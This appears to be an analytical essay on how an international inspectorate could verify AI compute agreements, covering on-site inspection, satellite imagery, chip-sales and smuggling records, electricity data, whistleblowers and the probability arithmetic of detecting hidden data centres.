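A correct chip count can be out of date the next day. If inspectors visit twice a year on average, at completely random times, there is about a 61% chance that no visit falls within a given three-month period. An owner could bring in undeclared chips, train a model and remove the chips without meeting an inspector.

The IAEA deals with a similar problem by leaving seals and cameras behind. If the seal on a container is intact and the camera shows that nobody opened it, the inspectors can rely on their earlier count. Scher and Thiergart would use cameras inside data centres and monitor what enters and leaves. A data hall is harder to seal than a store of nuclear material, because technicians constantly go in and out to replace parts. Cameras would need a clear view of the racks, and someone would have to compare each delivery with the register.

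During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union stationed monitors at a few of each other's missile assembly plants. Each sent 30 people to live near the other's plant, watch the perimeter, and check every departing object large enough to contain a banned missile. The later New START treaty dropped this arrangement, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. AI chips are also far smaller than missiles, so monitors would have to check many more boxes. Stationing monitors might still be worthwhile at a handful of the largest sites.

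Return visits help most when the inspectors change what they check. If one visit has a 36% chance of missing a violation, two independent visits have a 13% chance of both missing it. But visits that always start in the same hall aren't independent, because the owner learns where to put the undeclared chips.

### Costs and objections

Inspections would be cheap compared with the data centres. The IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022 and carried out around 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, which is roughly $52,000 per inspection even if the whole verification budget is counted. At that price, four visits a year to each of 96 AI sites would cost about $20 million, compared with Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion for one gigawatt of servers and networks. The real cost would be higher because a new inspectorate would have to develop equipment and train staff, but money is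 unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Interruptions could cost the owners more. Baker cautiously assumes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. At a site with 100,000 chips, 59 checks would then take up 5,900 chip-days, or about 0.02% of the site's annual capacity. But a training run can depend on all its chips working together, so stopping even a few at the wrong moment could hold up the rest. Inspectors could reduce the disruption by examining chips during scheduled maintenance, as long as the owner couldn't use maintenance to choose the inspection date.

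States may object that foreign inspectors violate their sovereignty and could act as spies. The Soviet Union rejected inspections for that reason in its first nuclear arms agreements with the United States. Yet by 1987 the two countries had agreed to inspect each other's missile sites, and they later shared the locations of their nuclear weapons bases. So rivals can accept very intrusive inspections when they care enough about the agreement. Baker cautions that states gave AI security a lower priority in 2023 than nuclear security, so they might not accept the same burden.

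Companies would also worry about trade secrets, such as the layout of a hall or the design of its cooling system. Nuclear inspectors work with escorts, and the host can check their equipment or supply some of it. At an AI site, the company could cover equipment unrelated to the chip count, provided the inspectors could confirm that the covers hid no chips.

The theft of model weights is a more serious concern. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. An inspector who connects the wrong device to a server might leave with years of a company's work. Inspectors who only count chips can avoid this risk fairly easily, because they don't need to connect anything to the servers. Meters pose some risk because they stay on the site and record data. To reduce it, Baker and colleagues propose letting both sides examine the meters' design, keeping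 the meters off the internet and limiting how much data they can send out.

That reply becomes less convincing as inspectors try to learn more about what the chips are doing. Some proposals involve repeating part of a training run in a data centre that both sides trust, to check that the owner described it truthfully. The owner would have to hand over code and data. Scher and Thiergart think that building a computer system both sides could trust might take years. An agreement that needed inspections soon would have to begin with counts, plans and simple meters, which reveal much less about how the chips are used.

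Military sites would be the hardest to inspect. A requirement to declare every data centre above 5 MW, for example, might cover some that run a government's classified networks. Scher and Thiergart advise states not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because this could make verification much harder. If a state put one there anyway, it could refuse inspectors entry on the grounds that it was protecting secrets unrelated to AI, and they would have no easy way to tell whether that was the real reason.

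## Combining the methods and counting the misses

The table compares incidental imagery, tasked imagery and inspection in four cases. "Measured" means somebody has compared a method's results with known sites. "Estimated" means the judgement comes from a calculation with assumed inputs, and "argued" means it comes from reasoning or from nuclear cases.

| Case | Incidental imagery | Tasked imagery | Targeted inspection |
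|---|---|---|---|
| New 100 MW site | Probably shows the building going up. Fails if nobody has a reason to look there. Measured, on sites that weren't hidden. | Probably identifies a data centre and gives its power to within a factor of 1.4. Fails without a cue, or if the provider withholds images. Measured, on well-documented sites. | Almost certainly finds the chips. Fails if the host refuses or delays entry. Argued. |
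| 10 MW in an existing building | Probably misses it, because little changes outside. Argued. | May show added cooling, or warm vents at night. Fails if the equipment suits the building's supposed business. Argued. | Probably finds the chips. Fails if nobody names the building. Argued. |
| Extra chips at a declared site | Almost always misses them, because they may need no new equipment outdoors. Argued. | Reliably reveals only a large excess, about double the declared power. Fails if the site had spare cooling. Estimated. | Probably finds them. Fails if inspectors check too few racks or overlook a room. Estimated. |
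| Concealed site, underground or on the seabed | May include an old picture of the construction. Fails if the work looked like mining or ordinary cable-laying. Argued. | May show vents, power lines or repair ships. Fails without a cue to the location. Argued. | Probably finds the chips if they are still there. Fails if inspectors go to the wrong place or arrive late. Argued. |

Only the top row contains measurements. The bottom row covers two different problems. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* suggests that an underground data centre may be easier to detect than an underwater one once it is running, but that its construction could be easier to disguise.

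### Why the chances multiply

Inspection looks best in every row, but only if the inspectors reach the right building. For an undeclared site, they usually need a cue, and then they have to get in before the owner moves the chips. The chance of finding the site is therefore a product:

Chance of a find = chance of a cue × chance of timely access after a cue × chance of finding the chips after access

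Suppose, for illustration, that a large site has an 80% chance of producing a cue, inspectors who have a cue get in on time in 90% of cases, and inspectors who get in find the chips in 95% of cases. The inspectorate would then find about 68% of such sites (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95). If the sites were better hidden and produced a cue only 20% of the time, it would find about 17%.

Now suppose a human source, such as a whistleblower, has a 30% chance of reporting a site, independently of what the images show. The chance of at least one cue rises from 80% to 86% for the large sites (1 − 0.2 × 0.7), and from 20% to 44% for the hidden ones (1 − 0.8 × 0.7). The inspectorate would then find about 74% of the large sites and 38% of the hidden ones. The next table shows what would happen to 100 sites of each kind.

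| Outcome | Large sites, images only | Large sites, images and source | Hidden sites, images only | Hidden sites, images and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 20 | 14 | 80 | 56 |
| Cue, but no timely access | 8 | 8.6 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Access, but chips not found | 3.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Found | 68.4 | 73.5 | 17.1 | 37.6 |

Most hidden sites that go undetected are missed because no cue leads inspectors to visit them. With images alone, a perfect search of every building visited would raise the share of hidden sites found only from 17% to 18%, while raising the chance of a cue from 20% to 30% would bring it to 26%. To find hidden sites, an inspectorate should therefore focus on getting more cues, and many of the best ones don't come from images.

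### Following the chips

Accounts of chip production and sales are useful because chips come from the same factories whether buyers install them in a new campus, a warehouse or a mine. In the Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten use, the owning company is known for 78% of the 20.2 million chips. The rest are grouped under Chinese buyers (1.12 million) and other owners (3.36 million).

Most of those other owners are probably not hiding anything. Epoch AI describes them as smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and research laboratories. It also estimates that five companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

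Koopmanschap and Barten write of 20.2 million "chips", but the figures are probably in H100-equivalents (H100e), because ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's total as 20 million H100e. One of Nvidia's B200s counts as about 2.5 H100e, so a million missing H100e could be only 400,000 physical chips.

Epoch AI's ownership accounts also don't record where chips are. Epoch can name the owner of 78% of the compute in this older total, but its database of sites covers only about 45% of current capacity. The ownership accounts generally count a chip when the supplier records the sale. That may be when the chip reaches a company that assembles servers, so it may not be in a data centre until weeks or months later.

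The totals also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google TPUs worth 2 million H100e, about a tenth of the older world total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a newer account, published in October 2026, that uses customs records to assign chips to countries. By that account, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China.

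Errors limit how small a hidden cluster these accounts could reveal. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a mistake that had inflated its category of other owners by about 1 million H100e, or 5% of the world total. That equals ten hidden sites of 100,000 H100e each, and is about as much compute as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced. A gap of that size could come from a bookkeeping error, and an error in the other direction could hide a real gap.

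### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed gap

Smuggled chips are the most obvious weakness in the sales accounts. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling has become public. Epoch AI assumes between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25% chosen partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

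C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced diverted chips through government records and trade data. It counted only chips that the documents named, over a six-month window, and says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

Chip accounts can still provide a useful cue when someone compares them with a count on site. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 across the company's sites. Neither number would have looked suspicious alone. The difference of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, since some GPUs could have been in transit or in storage, and Epoch AI's model allows for none of them having gone to China. But it gives an inspector a reason to ask Megaspeed where the remaining GPUs are.

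Trade statistics can reveal a similar gap for a whole country. Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. An inspectorate could use this gap to decide which trade route to investigate, but would still need shipping records or an informant to find a building.

Chip accounts help most with converted buildings, concealed sites and compute split across many addresses, because images are weakest in those cases. Wasil and colleagues point out that a country could keep chips out of the customs records by making its own.

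### Electricity, suppliers and people

Electricity records are most useful for a site of about 10 MW in an ordinary-looking building. At 1 MW, there are many more possible sites. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres of at least that size worldwide, and large hospitals, cold stores and telephone exchanges also draw steady power.

Besides generating its own electricity, an owner could avoid the records by putting the data centre inside a power plant, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. The plant already has heavy electrical equipment and cooling, and the chips could use some of its output before it reached the grid. Inspectors could compare the plant's fuel use with the electricity it delivered, though the host might control both figures.

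Suppliers know about purchases that don't change a building's appearance, so they can help detect extra chips at a declared site as well as hidden sites. A maker of chillers or transformers usually knows the delivery address. Banks can flag unusual payments, although a buyer can use shell companies to make them harder to interpret. There is also a precedent for following up a sale with a visit in the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, under which officials check buyers of American arms before granting a licence and after delivery.

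Chip makers sometimes make such visits themselves. A broker known as William was arranging a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, and the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still lists the deal's 2,400 chips among its cases of alleged smuggling, so a supplier's visit doesn't guarantee that the chips are legal.

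Some projects rent chips in someone else's data centre, so they have no building of their own to find. Images would be almost useless for detecting them, since the data centre could be a declared one with an honest owner. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes using financial intelligence to detect such rentals, and sting operations to catch chip owners who are willing to rent to a covert project.

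Whistleblowers can report almost any kind of violation, including a hidden room or a false register. Their value depends heavily on how many people know about the violation. If each employee had a 1% chance of reporting a site, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be about 10% with a staff of 10, 30% with a staff of 36 (1 − 0.99³⁶, about the chance assumed above), and 87% with a staff of 200. A state that chose loyal employees and watched them closely could make all these chances much lower.

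Rewards might make whistleblowers more likely to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case that Wasil and colleagues describe, three people shared $83 million after reporting that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. But an employee in a closed country would also need a safe way to make contact and probably a way to leave. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as ready to use but of "unclear effectiveness".

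### When methods fail together

The 38% figure is based on the assumption that the human source and the images fail independently. This is often too optimistic, because an owner who hides a site well from one method will probably try to hide it from the others.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat electricity records and images as independent, which is reasonable if the owner has only disguised the building. But if a state put its chips in a working aluminium smelter, both the building and its steady power use would look normal. Wasil and colleagues hope that the strengths of some methods will cover the weaknesses of others, but their list of evasion techniques suggests how a state could weaken several methods at once. An underground hall beside a power plant, with a very small staff, would weaken remote sensing, energy monitoring and whistleblowing.

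Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Those three seem less independent of each other than they are of the technical layers. A crew too loyal to contact a whistleblower hotline is also more likely to lie in an interview.

Suppose two methods each find half of all hidden sites. If their failures were independent, together they would find 75%. But suppose half the owners are careless and half are careful, and each method finds 90% of the careless owners' sites and 10% of the careful owners'. Each method still finds half of all sites. If their failures are independent within each group, together they find 99% of the careless owners' sites and 19% of the careful owners', or 59% overall. Nearly all the missed sites belong to careful owners, who are probably the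 ones an inspectorate worries about most.

In the earlier calculation, the worst case is that the source would also have reported every hidden site that images reveal. The chance of a cue would then be 30% instead of 44%, and the inspectorate would find 26% of the hidden sites instead of 38%. For large sites, a source who knew only about sites that the images also revealed would add nothing, and the figure would stay at 68%.

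When every step must succeed, shared causes instead raise the chance of a find. If a find required both methods in the example to work, its chance would be 41%, not the 25% expected if the methods were independent, because both would tend to succeed against the same careless owners. Similarly, a very large site is easier to notice and takes longer to empty, so multiplying averages for a mixed group of sites can understate the inspectorate's chance of success. One step can also make another less likely to succeed. For example, a newspaper that publishes a satellite picture of a suspected site gives the inspectorate a cue but also warns the owner.

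Estimates that agree can still share an error. For chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e and Epoch AI estimated 660,000, with heavily overlapping ranges. But ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank whose work also strongly influenced part of Epoch AI's model. A mistake in the think tank's assumptions could therefore have affected both estimates.

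ChinaTalk's estimates of all the compute available to China are a better example of independent checking. One analyst added up the supply of chips, another worked out how much compute Chinese models would need, and they compared results only after finishing. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The supply estimate has a 90% interval from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. More than a third of the estimated supply is compute in other countries that Chinese companies can use remotely. The agreement supports the rough total, but an inspectorate couldn't use it to rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e.

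### What an empty search proves

If a search finds nothing, the chance that a hidden site exists goes down, but how far depends on the search's sensitivity. Let *p* be the chance before the search and *s* the sensitivity. If the search raises no false alarms, the chance afterwards is

*p*(1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *ps*)

Suppose an inspectorate thinks there is a 10% chance that a country has a hidden site. If a search with 80% sensitivity finds nothing, that chance falls to about 2% (0.02 ÷ 0.92). With 20% sensitivity, it falls only to about 8% (0.08 ÷ 0.98). The inspectorate would learn little from the second search, even if it covered thousands of images and took months.

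Repeating a weak search can help if each attempt has a new chance of success. Five independent searches with 20% sensitivity would lower the 10% chance to about 3.5% if they all found nothing. Independence might be realistic if the earlier searches had failed because of cloud. If they failed because the chips were inside a normal-looking factory, five more pictures of its roof would leave the chance at about 8%.

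The result also depends on the starting figure. If a credible informant had already raised the chance to 50%, an empty search with 80% sensitivity would still leave it at 17%. Two governments with different intelligence could therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same images. An inspectorate should report the sensitivity of its search for each size and type of site, and explain its estimate, so that each government can do its own calculation.

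### A procedure for a verifier

The same kind of calculation can help a verifier decide when to ask for access. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an industrial building contains undeclared AI compute. A sharp image then shows a pattern of cooling equipment that is 20 times as common at AI data centres as at other industrial buildings. The chance rises to about 17%, which is enough to ask the owner for an explanation. If electricity records then show a load pattern that is 10 times as common at AI data centres, and the two clues are independent, the chance rises to about 67%, and a request for access is easy to justify.

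But a cryptocurrency mine could produce both clues. If mines were the main alternative explanation, the electricity records would add very little, and the verifier would need evidence that distinguishes a mine from an AI data center, such as a delivery record for AI chips. The ratios here are invented, and a verifier would have to estimate real ones from known buildings.

A verifier could proceed as follows.

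1. Before looking at any images, decide how much undeclared compute would matter, where it could be, and how likely the planned search is to find it in each kind of place. Writing these estimates down first makes it harder to overstate an empty result later.

2. Check the material that already exists. This means dated images from the free archives, older high-resolution images, and any available records of chips, customs and electricity. Mark places with cloudy, blurred or outdated images as unsearched.

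3. Order only images that could change the decision. For a suspected new site, buy a nearly vertical optical image with a resolution of about 30 cm, and another when the cooling equipment should be in place. For an existing building, compare a new image with one from before the suspected conversion, and add a thermal image taken at night. Use radar if cloud is the problem, and a supplier in another country if the first one withholds images.

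4. For extra chips at a declared site, go straight to a routine inspection. Waiting for a suspicious image would usually mean waiting forever.

5. Ask for an explanation when one good clue points to a site, and for access when a second clue with a different cause supports it. Ask for access at once if a credible informant says that the owner is about to move the chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. Governments could agree in advance on how much evidence the judge would need.

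6. Order the next images before sending the request, because the request will alert the owner. If the host refuses entry to protect other secrets, propose measurements from outside. The Federal Foreign Office volume on nuclear disarmament describes sensors that a host allows near a sensitive site in place of entry. For a data centre, this could be a meter at the substation.

7. Report "undeclared compute found" only when inspectors or reliable records have identified the chips. Report "nothing found" when the search covered the planned area, and always give its estimated sensitivity.

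8. Report "not determined" when the evidence can't distinguish an AI data centre from another use, when usable images are missing for the important dates, or when the host refuses access or delays it long enough to move the chips. An empty hall with enough power and cooling for thousands of chips also belongs here if nobody can establish what it held. The report should list any refusal separately, name the evidence that would settle the question, and set a date for trying again.
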